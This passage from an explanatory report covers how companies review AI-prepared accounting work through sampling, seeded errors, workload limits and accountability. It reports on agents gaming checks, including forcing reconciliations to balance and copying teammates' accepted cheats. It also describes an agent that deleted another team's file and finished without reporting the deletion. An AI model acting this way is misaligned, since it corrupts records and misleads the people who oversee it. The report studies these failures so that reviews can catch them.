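Here *C* is next year's cash flow, *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the cash flow's perpetual growth rate. The agent uses a forecast cash flow of $4 million, a growth rate of 3% and a discount rate of 11%. That gives a value of $50 million, so the agent proposes no write-off.

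The reviewer forms an independent expectation before she opens the agent's figure, because seeing its 3% growth first would make the review an informed check. She estimates the inputs herself and writes down a range. She agrees with the $4 million, which comes from a signed customer contract. From the business's past sales she expects growth of between 1.5% and 2.5%, and treasury staff give her a discount rate of between 11% and 12%. These inputs give a value of about $38 million to $47 million. She also decides in advance to investigate any figure outside that range.

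The agent's $50 million estimate is above her range because it assumes 3% growth, which is higher than any growth rate in her range. She would accept its discount rate, so she can focus on asking for evidence of 3% growth. Her estimates run from well below $45 million to slightly above it, so she hasn't shown that a write-off is necessary. But she has reduced a long calculation to one or two assumptions that people can debate, without needing to know how the model produced them.

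The method fails if her sales history came from a summary the same agent wrote, or if her expected range is too broad to catch errors. A range of $30 million to $60 million would have included the agent's answer.

Doing this for each of 12,000 invoices would take far too long, but a reviewer can check many of them together against one expected total. In the earlier example of a company that buys $40 million of one-year contracts evenly through the year, about half the cost, or roughly $20 million, should still be prepaid at year-end. If the agent's entries show only $3 million, the reviewer knows something is wrong before opening any contracts. The reviewer would not find the $13,500 missing from one licence this way.

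### When the books balance but are wrong

An agent can make the two sides of a bank reconciliation agree for the wrong reason, so agreement alone does not show that the reconciliation is correct. Suppose the books and the bank statement differ by $38,417.62, and the books contain 25 unmatched payments that add up to $100,000. There are about 33.6 million ways to choose some or all of the 25 payments, but only about 10 million possible totals, counted in cents. On average, more than three combinations produce each total, and at most one of them can be the true list of payments that have not reached the bank.

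A clerk would be unlikely to find a false combination by hand, but software can search for one quickly, and the result looks like a perfect reconciliation. Confirming that the difference is zero won't catch this, so the reviewer has to check the listed payments one by one, for example by seeing whether they appear on the next month's statement.

Researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Reward hacking doesn't require an intent to deceive. If an agent's goal is to bring a difference to zero, a false match may be the easiest way to do it.

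A better test compares the finished books with books that someone competent has prepared separately. Penrose's 2025 AccountingBench took this approach. According to Benchek and colleagues, it had agents close the books of one real software company and compared the results with a human certified accountant's work. Few companies could afford to do all the work twice every month, but they could do it for a few accounts.

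One experiment by Tumpati and colleagues suggests that feedback from a check can cause some errors while correcting others. When a model's balance sheet disagreed with its own entries, the software reported the size of each difference and allowed one revision. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points across three model families. But some document bundles contained deliberate contradictions, such as two different closing balances, which the model should have reported instead of producing a balance sheet. With the feedback, smaller models became 13 to 52 percentage points worse at identifying these contradictions.

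Telling a model that its figures disagree may push it to make them agree, even when the documents can't be reconciled. A company could create the same pressure by measuring its agent by the number of accounts with no unexplained difference. It would be safer to accept "unable to reconcile" as a result and refer those cases to a person.

Some models cheat far more often than others when they work as agents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figure was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds figures of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini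 3.8 Flash.

In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A reviewer who checked only whether there was enough space would have found no problem.

If the same rates applied to the 600 bank reconciliations in the earlier example, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on about five a year and Gemini 4 Neon on 48. They may not apply, because Gray Swan's scenarios are not bank reconciliations. The estimates are also imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, for example, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Still, the gap between the best and worst models is far too large for chance to explain, so the choice of model affects how much a reviewer can infer from a balanced account.

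Catching a false entry may not stop other agents from repeating it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

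The habit also carried over to new work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. These were not accounting tasks, and the instruction about visible tests may have encouraged shortcuts. But many companies will let an agent consult previous months' reconciliations as examples. If an earlier agent forced a reconciliation to balance, marking it "rejected" may not stop later agents from doing the same. The company should keep the false reconciliation for its auditors and remove it from the files its agents can read.

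## How to design and measure a review that still catches errors

A company with 600 hours of reviewers' time a month for 60,000 AI-prepared invoices can spend 36 seconds on each invoice, or several minutes on some and none on most. The second option usually uses the time better, as long as the company chooses the invoices well and measures what its reviewers miss.

### A review for 60,000 invoices

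In the first step of the review, ordinary software checks every invoice against fixed rules. It compares quantities and prices with the order and the delivery record, looks for duplicates, and holds any payment to a changed bank account. It also holds invoices that mention a licence, subscription or annual fee. Suppose 2,400 invoices fail a rule and go to a person.

People review another 3,000 invoices in full because the invoices are large or novel, or because the payments would be hard to reverse. Large might mean above $10,000. An invoice is novel if it comes from a new supplier or involves a kind of contract the agent has not handled before. A payment to a foreign account may be hard to reverse. Reid and colleagues suggest a similar division for AI agents in general, in which automated rules handle only low-risk, reversible actions.

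The agent should not decide which invoices get a full review. If it misread $91,000 as $9,100, it would exempt its own mistake from that review. The software can take the amount from the purchase order instead. It can also add up each supplier's invoices, so nobody avoids review by splitting a $30,000 bill into four.

After the agent has finished, the software picks 300 of the remaining 54,600 invoices at random. A reviewer codes these again from the original documents without seeing the agent's entries. This also keeps reviewers in practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that people who oversee AI should regularly do the underlying task without it.

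The table shows how the company could divide the 600 hours. The volumes and times are assumptions.

| Work | Invoices a month | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices that fail a fixed rule | 2,400 | 4 | 160 |
| Large, novel or hard-to-reverse invoices | 3,000 | 6 | 300 |
| Random re-performance | 300 | 10 | 50 |
| Seeded errors, including their preparation | 50 | 20 | 17 |
| Searches for similar errors after one turns up | Varies | Varies | 73 |

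Suppose the agent makes 600 errors, with 150 in the invoices that fail a rule, 150 in the large, novel or hard-to-reverse ones, and 300 in the rest. If reviewers have enough time to catch 80% of the errors in the first two groups, they miss 60. Almost nobody checks the rest, so about 360 invoices stay wrong in total. If hurried reviewers instead check every invoice and catch 30% of the errors, 420 stay wrong.

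That is a modest improvement in the total, but the remaining errors matter less. The hurried reviewers would miss 105 of the 150 errors in the large, novel or hard-to-reverse invoices, while the new arrangement would miss 30. Of the invoices reviewers see, 5.6% now contain errors instead of 1%, which may weaken the low-prevalence effect.

### Stopping when the queue is too long

This plan works only if reviewers keep the time it gives them. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If the load goes over the limit, the company should slow the process, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

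The 5,400 invoices that people review in full come to about 64 a day for each of four reviewers. At just over five minutes each, 80 invoices would take nearly seven hours, so 80 is a reasonable daily limit per reviewer. The company could stop the agent from submitting low-priority invoices whenever more than 640 are waiting, which is two days' work for the team at that limit. Reviewers would take invoices close to their due date first. The software should never clear a backlog by approving invoices automatically, and the manager responsible for the backlog should not be able to raise the limit alone.

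The EU limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, although researchers know little about how performance changes over a session. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more after ten minutes. Reading invoices is less monotonous, so accountants can probably work for longer. A company can test this by comparing how many seeded errors its reviewers catch early and late in the day.

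### Why the sample must include confident entries

The random sample must include entries that the agent marked as confident, because otherwise nobody is likely to check them. Suppose 50,000 of the 54,600 remaining invoices have high confidence scores, and 200 of those (0.4%) are wrong. The other 4,600 have low scores, and 100 of them (2.2%) are wrong. A company that samples only the low-scoring invoices will overestimate the agent's error rate and miss two-thirds of the errors.

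*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar problem in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. In one version, staff review only the cases that an AI flags. In another, they also carry out ordinary reviews, which can find errors in cases the AI did not flag. The first version brought 21 jurisdictions to the target for payment errors when the AI flagged every error it was capable of detecting. The combined version brought 25 to the target even when the AI flagged only 60% of those errors. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the reason for the gap also applies to invoices, because getting better at detecting some kinds of error does not reveal the kinds that the AI cannot detect.

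### What a random sample can show

By the formula for clean samples given earlier, if 299 randomly selected invoices contain no errors, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires 2,995 invoices without an error. Reviewing that many at ten minutes each would take about 500 hours, most of the team's working hours for the month. The team could instead use ten monthly samples of 300 with no errors, but only if the agent stayed the same throughout.

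Most samples will contain at least one error. If 300 of the 54,600 invoices are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 19% chance of containing none. If the sample contains two errors, the company can say only that the error rate is below about 2.1%.

Sampling also leaves nearly all individual errors in the books. The company corrects the one or two in the sample, and about 298 remain. Searching more widely for errors with the same cause helps, but only after the sample has found one. If the agent misreads 50 invoices from one supplier every month, a sample of 300 has a 24% chance of including at least one of them in a given month, and an 81% chance over six months.

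Finding a problem within six months may be soon enough when the agent charges stationery to the wrong department, but it is too slow when each error harms someone, as when an employer withholds too much tax from people's pay. Such items need an individual check, whatever their size.

### What seeded errors can show

Re-performing a random sample of unreviewed invoices measures the agent's accuracy. To measure the reviewers, the company can plant known errors among the invoices they check. If the reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. Narrowing that to about five percentage points either way would take around 250 planted errors, or five months' worth at 50 a month.

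The result depends on which errors the company plants. A payment to "Test Supplier Ltd" would be too easy to catch to be a useful test. A better test reuses the agent's real mistakes, in its usual layout and wording, and includes some that are hard to spot. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a careful version of this method for scientific papers. The researchers planted subtle, clear and blatant errors of four types, and spread 12 errors over three copies of each paper so that no copy contained too many. They also had a clean copy reviewed to count false alarms. An accounts department should count false alarms too, since a reviewer who rejects every invoice would catch every planted error.

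The company should also plant some errors before the fixed rules run. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that both AI monitors and people miss. In the invoice example, reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, but half of the errors never reach them, so the whole process catches only about 40%. A company that reports only the 80% figure would make its control look twice as effective as it is.

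### Evidence from airports and laboratories

Airport screening provides the best evidence that planted errors measure something real. Threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was planted.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests, with the odds of catching the real item about 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in score.

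However, screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower share than they caught of the planted ones. A company can therefore use seeded errors to compare reviewers or notice a decline, but its reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of real errors than of seeded ones.

One reason is that planted images can look odd. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images. About a third had visible flaws or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Planted images can also become too familiar or too easy. As average scores rose at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the scores became less useful for telling good screeners from weaker ones.

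Buser and colleagues found that a rough comparison between screeners needs about 100 planted images per screener. They recommend a higher standard if a score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, and meeting it took 159 to 324 images per screener. Four invoice reviewers who share 50 seeded errors a month would need eight months to reach 100 each, so the company should start by judging the team as a whole. The company also needs complete records. GAO found that some US airports had not sent all their results to the national database, which limited the government's use of them to improve training.

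Seeding may also make people better at finding real errors, but this is less certain. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, people found 68.0% of rare targets when none were planted and 75.6% when some were. In another, planting only one type of target did not help people find the other type. Seeding only duplicate invoices might therefore not help reviewers notice costs recorded in the wrong year.

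Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested two readers per image against a single reader who also saw many planted targets. In their more realistic experiment, planting targets raised both correct detections and false alarms, and people became no better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Planting errors could still be worthwhile for invoices, because a false alarm might take a few minutes to check and a missed error might cost hundreds of dollars.

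There is less evidence about AI-prepared work. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command was in effect a seeded-error trial, and most testers failed it. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The study involved one model and no human reviewers. No published trial seems to have measured how many seeded errors accountants catch in AI-prepared accounting entries.

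### Keeping seeded errors out of the ledger

A seeded error is a false record that could distort the accounts or misdirect a payment if it reached the ledger. The company can reduce this risk by planting an altered copy of a real invoice and holding the original. Software that the reviewers do not control keeps a list of the copies and blocks them from posting or payment, even if a reviewer approves them. The reviewer then receives the original, just as an airport screener examines a bag again without the planted image.

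Someone who does not approve invoices should check every day that the number of copies withdrawn matches the number planted. The list of planted copies should be time-stamped before they go in. Otherwise, a manager whose sham invoice gets caught could say it was only a test.

Errors planted among invoices that post automatically are riskier, because no reviewer checks those invoices before they reach the ledger. The company could test that part of the process on a separate copy of its accounting system. A company that can't reliably block its own planted errors should do all its testing on the copy, although reviewers who know they are being tested will probably try harder than usual.

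### Estimating the errors that two reviewers both missed

A company can also estimate how many real errors it is missing by having two reviewers check the same invoices separately. If the first finds *n*₁ errors, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* errors appear on both lists, the second reviewer found *m*/*n*₁ of the first reviewer's errors. If the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, that fraction estimates the second reviewer's detection rate for all errors. Dividing the second reviewer's finds by it gives the estimated total:

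*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Subtracting the errors that at least one reviewer found gives the number that both missed. In each row of the table, the true number of errors is 100 and each reviewer finds 60.

| How the reviewers' finds are related | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated missed by both | Really missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 36 | 100 | 16 | 16 |
| Neither can see 25 of the errors | 48 | 75 | 3 | 28 |
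| They look for different kinds of error | 25 | 144 | 49 | 5 |

The second row is the most worrying because the two lists agree so well that the review looks almost perfect. It is probably also the most common. Chen and Howe cite earlier research in which one searcher tended to miss the same targets as the other, and two accountants who read the same incomplete screen would also tend to miss the same errors. The company should therefore usually treat the estimate as a minimum.

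An organisation can test the method on errors it has seeded, since it knows how many there are. If the formula estimates that 3 seeded errors escaped both reviewers when 28 did, its estimate for real errors is probably far too low as well.

The same problem affects AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Combining all the systems raised the total to 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Omissions like these would not appear on any reviewer's list, so the overlap between lists would not reveal them.

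A second review of 1,800 invoices that people already check would include about 100 errors and take roughly 150 hours. Most companies could do that once a year, but not every month.

### What common indicators can and cannot show

Many companies will rely on figures that their software already records. These are cheap and worth having, but none of them measures detection.

| Indicator | What it can show | What it cannot show |
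|---|---|---|
| Override rate | A sudden change in the agent or the reviewers | Which of the two changed |
| Time per item | That a reviewer had too little time to open the contract | That a reviewer with enough time read it |
| Approvals per hour | Whether the workload fits the staff, and when reviewers rush | Whether the approvals were right |
| Age of the queue | A shortage of reviewers | Whether a short queue reflects efficiency or skimming |
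| Seeded errors caught | How well reviewers catch the kinds of error planted | How well they catch other kinds |

The override rate is more useful when someone also repeats the review on a sample of invoices that reviewers have already handled. In the example, reviewers correct 240 of 5,400 invoices, or 4.4%. If that rate falls to 2% and the sample has fewer uncorrected errors than before, the agent has probably improved. More uncorrected errors would probably mean that reviewers are checking less closely.

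Time per item and approvals per hour are dangerous targets, because a reviewer can meet either without reading the invoices carefully. Lijo calculates how much time a company might lose to skimming if an average error takes ten hours to correct. A reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are can save about 12 minutes per task, and a manager who looks only at the time sheet would reward that. But the company loses a net 33.5 minutes once it has dealt with the extra errors.

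### Whether the review costs more than the AI saves

To compare time saved with errors added, Lijo also suggests dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. The result is the loss per error, in minutes, at which the AI stops being worthwhile.

Suppose a clerk used to spend five minutes preparing each invoice and a manager spent three minutes reviewing it, and 0.4% were still wrong afterwards. With the agent, the company spends an average of 0.6 minutes per invoice, and 0.6% are wrong. It saves 7.4 minutes per invoice but adds two errors per thousand invoices, so it saves 3,700 minutes for each extra error. At the earlier figure of $1 a minute, the company would break even if each extra error cost $3,700, far above the average of $250. Even if the company doubled its review hours, it would still save 6.8 minutes per invoice.

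So the cost of review is a weak objection to using an agent for invoices, although the calculation leaves out the cost of the AI itself. The objection is much stronger for an impairment estimate, because a proper check can take almost as long as doing the work.

A company can still waste money by reviewing the wrong items. In Lijo's model, checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above:

*κ*/(*c* − *R*)

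Here *κ* is the average time needed to find an error that is present, *c* is the time lost if it is missed, and *R* is the time needed to correct it during the review, all in minutes. If these are 3, 250 and 10, the threshold is 1.25%. A full review is worthwhile for the large, novel or hard-to-reverse invoices, because 5% of them are wrong and an error in one probably wastes more time than average. Checking each of the remaining 54,600 is not worthwhile, because only 0.55% of them are wrong.

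The company needs evidence that the rate is that low. Two errors in one monthly sample of 300 would not be enough, because the true rate could still be as high as 2.1%. Ten errors in six months of samples would put the upper limit at about 0.9%, if nobody had changed the agent during those months.

The company needs the sample to justify leaving 54,300 invoices unchecked. The sample costs about $3,000 a month in reviewers' time and finds fewer than two errors on average, worth perhaps $400, so it looks like poor value if its only purpose is to correct errors.

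Another way to save money is to make each check quicker. For example, the approval screen could open the contract at the page that gives the licence dates. In Lijo's model, quicker checks reduce the number of errors that get through. A more accurate AI shortens the work but does not reduce that number until it is accurate enough to need no checking.

### When to check after posting

Approval before posting is best for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money to a new bank account. For many accounting entries, a detective control after posting works as well or better.

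An invoice leads to both a payment and an accounting entry, and the company can check them at different times. The $18,000 for the software licence may be hard to recover once paid, so the company needs to check the payment before sending it. It can correct the entry until the books close, so a reviewer could check all the year's annual contracts together, sorted by start date. She would spot a repeated mistake more easily in that list than in invoices that arrive one at a time over several weeks.

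Only a later check can catch an entry the agent never made, such as the missing monthly expense in Emett and colleagues' example. The accounting team noticed the omission at month-end, but the discovery lengthened the close and contributed to an adjustment the following month. The team then added alerts for changes in billing patterns and set limits above which an unexplained difference triggers an immediate investigation.

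Reviews done after entries post are easier to skip than approvals required beforehand. An invoice that needs approval stays unpaid until someone acts, and the supplier will eventually complain. But if a reviewer misses the Friday check of posted entries, nobody outside the department will notice. The company can fix this by setting its software to block the month-end close until someone has finished the review and resolved the differences.

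## Who answers for an error that a person approved

Suppose the company with $40 million of annual contracts finds, after publishing its accounts, that its AI agent charged the full cost of every contract to the year of purchase. Prepaid assets are about $20 million too low, and the company has to restate the accounts. The system's log records who approved each entry. It probably doesn't record which manager gave the approvers 36 seconds per invoice, or which analyst left the contract dates off the approvers' screen.

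### From the approval screen to the chief executive

Several people above the approver also vouch for the figures. The control owner answers for whether the approval step works. A senior manager, such as the head of accounting, may then sign a sub-certification, an internal statement to the chief executive and chief financial officer that the figures and controls in one area are sound. The two executives rely on these statements when they sign the public certificates.

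Lynn (2022) notes in *One More Anniversary* that neither the Sarbanes-Oxley Act nor the SEC's rules require sub-certifications. Lynn, a lawyer who has worked at the SEC, explains that they can be important evidence of what an executive believed. In a criminal case, prosecutors would have to prove that the executive knew the report was wrong, which is harder if subordinates had stated in writing that it was right. He adds that some people see sub-certifications as a way for executives to pass responsibility to their employees.

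The executives make two certifications under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Section 302 certification covers both the company's report and the controls behind it. The Section 906 certification covers only the report but carries criminal penalties.

| Who vouches | What the person attests | What can follow if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | She checked the entry and accepted it | Discipline by her employer |
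| Control owner | The approval step works | Discipline by the employer |
| Manager who sub-certifies | The figures and controls in one area are sound | Discipline by the employer |
| Chief executive and chief financial officer, section 302 | They have reviewed the report and know of no material falsehood or misleading omission; the accounts fairly present the company's position; they are responsible for internal controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors and audit committee about serious deficiencies and certain frauds | A civil case by the SEC |
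| Chief executive and chief financial officer, section 906 | The report fully complies with the reporting rules and fairly presents the company's position | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison for a knowing violation, or $5 million and 20 years for a wilful one |

Both levels of penalty under section 906 apply only if the executive knew that the report did not comply. If the agent misread the contracts and nobody told the executives, they have not committed this crime.

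That gives executives an awkward reason not to measure their reviewers. A chief financial officer who learns that approvers catch only 30% of seeded errors has information that could later count against her. Section 302 weakens that reason, because she must also certify that she has evaluated the controls. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) also requires her to certify that the company has procedures to bring material information to her attention. She could still commission an evaluation that only counts signatures, and it would probably show no problems.

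Executives can lose money without a criminal conviction. If misconduct leads to a restatement, section 304 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to repay any bonus, incentive pay or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the company first issued the faulty accounts. They must also give up profits from selling the company's shares in that period. Section 304 does not specify whose misconduct counts. An agent's misreading of contracts would probably not qualify by itself, but the answer might be less clear if a manager had told approvers to click through a backlog.

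### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, and the technology and the people who designed and managed it escape most of it.

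One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Thinking there was too much water, the operators shut off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Early press coverage mostly blamed the operators. A presidential commission recognised wider problems but still concluded that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

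The operators made mistakes, but the control room had no direct gauge for one important water level. They had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

Someone who approves AI-prepared accounts could be in a similar position, since she accepted a wrong entry. Whether it is fair to blame her depends on whether she had what she needed to catch the error.

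| What she needed | She had it if | Who could have provided it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | She had three minutes for a contract that takes two to check | The manager who sets volume and staffing |
| Source documents | She could open the contract from the approval screen | The analyst who designed the screen |
| Competence | She had learned how prepaid costs work and what mistakes the agent makes | The head of accounting who assigned and trained her |
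| Authority to reject | She could send the entry back even if this delayed the month-end close | The finance director who can overrule her |

If she had all four and approved the entry without opening the contract, most of the blame is hers. If she had only 36 seconds, too little time to open the contract, Elish's concept fits well. Authority is the hardest of the four for an outsider to judge. Every approval screen may have a Reject button, but an approver will learn not to use it if her manager complains each time the queue grows.

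Seeded errors can help show whether an approver was careless or the check was too hard to do reliably. If all four approvers catch about 30% of seeded wrong-year errors, missing a real one is weak evidence of carelessness. If three catch 80% and the fourth catches 20%, a miss by the fourth is stronger evidence, although comparing individuals reliably takes many months of results.

The comparison with Three Mile Island is limited because the operators had to interpret a confusing emergency as it unfolded. An approver works under the same conditions every day, so she has many chances to notice that she can't do the job properly and to tell someone.

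### The case for holding the approver responsible

A person who must answer for an error has a reason to look for it, as the pairs in Cymek's experiment did when they expected individual feedback. If a company excused every approver who felt rushed, some would stop checking even when they had time. Emett and colleagues recommend that companies set clear consequences for negligent oversight of AI, along with retraining and escalation for repeated violations.

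Injured parties also need someone to hold to account, and an AI agent has no salary or licence to lose. Organisations can be hard to hold responsible too. After a controversy over AI errors in a Deloitte report for a Canadian province, someone complained to the accounting regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador. Canadian Accountant reports that the regulator said in May 2026 that it could not investigate because the province had hired Deloitte Inc., not Deloitte LLP. A complaint against a named, licensed accountant might have avoided that problem.

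The approver also accepted the role. By approving the entry, she tells everyone above her that she checked it, and often only she knows whether she did. If she could not check it, she could have declined to approve it. Several audit firms apply similar reasoning to their own staff. They told PCAOB staff in 2024 that an employee who uses generative AI remains responsible for the results, and that supervisors must review AI-assisted work as diligently as any other. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that people should review AI output as if an intern or new hire had prepared it.

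These arguments are convincing when the approver had a fair chance to catch the error, but much weaker when she did not. Fear of punishment can't give her more time, and it may make her less willing to admit that she is skimming. If she took the job when the company had 12,000 invoices a month, she did not agree to review five times as many in the same hours. Investors who lost money on the restatement gain little when an accounts clerk loses her job. They need a claim against the company or its executives.

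Blame can also fall on more than one person. An approver can be at fault for pretending to have read a contract, and her manager for making it impossible to read every contract she was given.

### Who paid for Deloitte Australia's errors

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the IT system that automates welfare penalties. The report, published in July 2025, cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Fortune, 2025).

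Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors. He recognised the fake titles because he knew his colleagues' work, according to Accounting Times' *Partner responsible for Deloitte AI bungle reportedly leaving the firm* (2025). Deloitte's reviewers could have caught the fake titles without that knowledge by looking up each reference.

Deloitte gave two accounts of its review. In a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance later released, the firm said its team had used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. It said everyone on the team had received training that covered the need to check AI output against source materials. Staff had reviewed the output, corrected some errors and missed others. Six weeks later, the firm's chief executive apologised in a letter (Deloitte, 2025) and took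 responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

If the reviewers followed the required process and still missed a dozen fake references, the firm may have designed a weak review. If they didn't follow it, more of the fault is theirs. Neither letter mentions how long the reviewers had or who set their deadline, so outsiders can't tell whether they had a fair chance to catch the errors.

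Deloitte bore part of the cost. DEWR demanded the return of the final instalment, and Deloitte repaid the A$97,587.11, about 22% of its fee, and kept roughly A$342,000. It also faced a potentially larger loss because in December 2025 Australia's finance department was reviewing its listing as an approved government supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

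Individuals also seem to have faced consequences. DEWR's secretary told senators that she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output, though she did not know how many. The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) adds that the partner responsible was "retiring" from the partnership, but it relies on an unnamed source for this.

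The errors also made work for the client, DEWR. Its officials spent weeks seeking explanations and complained that Deloitte had never told them that AI caused the errors. The department published a corrected report in October 2025 and, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), corrected it again in February 2026. Deloitte maintained that its findings were unaffected. According to HRD's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company*, Rudge was not persuaded, because replacing fake references with new ones did not clearly show that the original claims had rested on evidence.

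This case is only partly a moral crumple zone. A partner has far more control over staffing and deadlines than an invoice approver does, and the staff did not bear all the consequences, because the firm also lost money and reputation. The team also chose to use AI for citations, a task that DEWR's agreement with Deloitte did not cover. The concept might fit the junior staff, depending on the time and instructions they had. The document was a consulting report, so nobody had certified it under Sarbanes-Oxley.

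Deloitte faced a similar dispute in Western Australia in October 2026. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the state government asked for a refund of the A$166,000 it had paid for a report on merging three universities. The report cited sources that do not exist. The Guardian also found that the report gave the total of two costs as A$399 million, when they add up to A$659 million. It is unclear whether AI caused the wrong total, and Deloitte may have written this report before it disciplined anyone over the earlier one. But a spreadsheet formula would have caught the A$260 million addition error whether or not anyone feared being blamed for it.

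### Making someone answer for the workload

A company could hold the manager who decides approvers' volume and staffing accountable for errors the approvers had no time to catch. Emett and colleagues say the owner of an AI system should have the authority to change it as well as accountability for its results, and the same principle suits a review. Each quarter, that manager could sign a sub-certification with actual figures, such as 60,000 invoices a month, 600 hours of review and 30% of deliberately planted errors caught.

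Lynn points out that specific sub-certifications protect executives better than vague ones. These figures, if bad, would instead expose a chief financial officer who had read them, because she could hardly claim to believe that the review worked. She would have a strong reason to pay for more reviewers or slow the agent down.

But the manager who signs may not control the budget. If the finance director halved the team, blame for the resulting errors could shift unfairly from the approvers to the manager. The sub-certification should therefore also name whoever approved the staffing. Approvers might relax if they think someone else will be held responsible for errors, so they should still answer for checks that they had time to do and skipped.

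Another remedy is to record when an approver asks for more time, for example with a "not enough time to check" button next to Approve and Reject. If approvers press it for 9,000 invoices in a month, and each invoice takes three minutes to check, the manager has to find 450 hours of review time, reduce the volume or accept the risk in writing. If one of those invoices turns out to be wrong, the company can see who decided to let it through.

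The button is easy to add, but it only works if approvers are willing to press it. Someone whose bonus depends on clearing the queue may not, and a nervous approver might press it for everything as protection. A month without requests doesn't necessarily mean that approvers have enough time. If they spend 36 seconds on each contract and nobody has asked for more, they may be afraid to ask or may not realise what they are missing.

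There is little evidence about how well either remedy works. If a company adopts only one, holding the person who sets the workload responsible is probably the better choice, because that person can change the conditions and the remedy does not rely on junior staff to complain. Recording requests would help show whether that person knew about the problem. But if nobody has to respond to the requests, the record might protect an approver after an error without making another error less likely.
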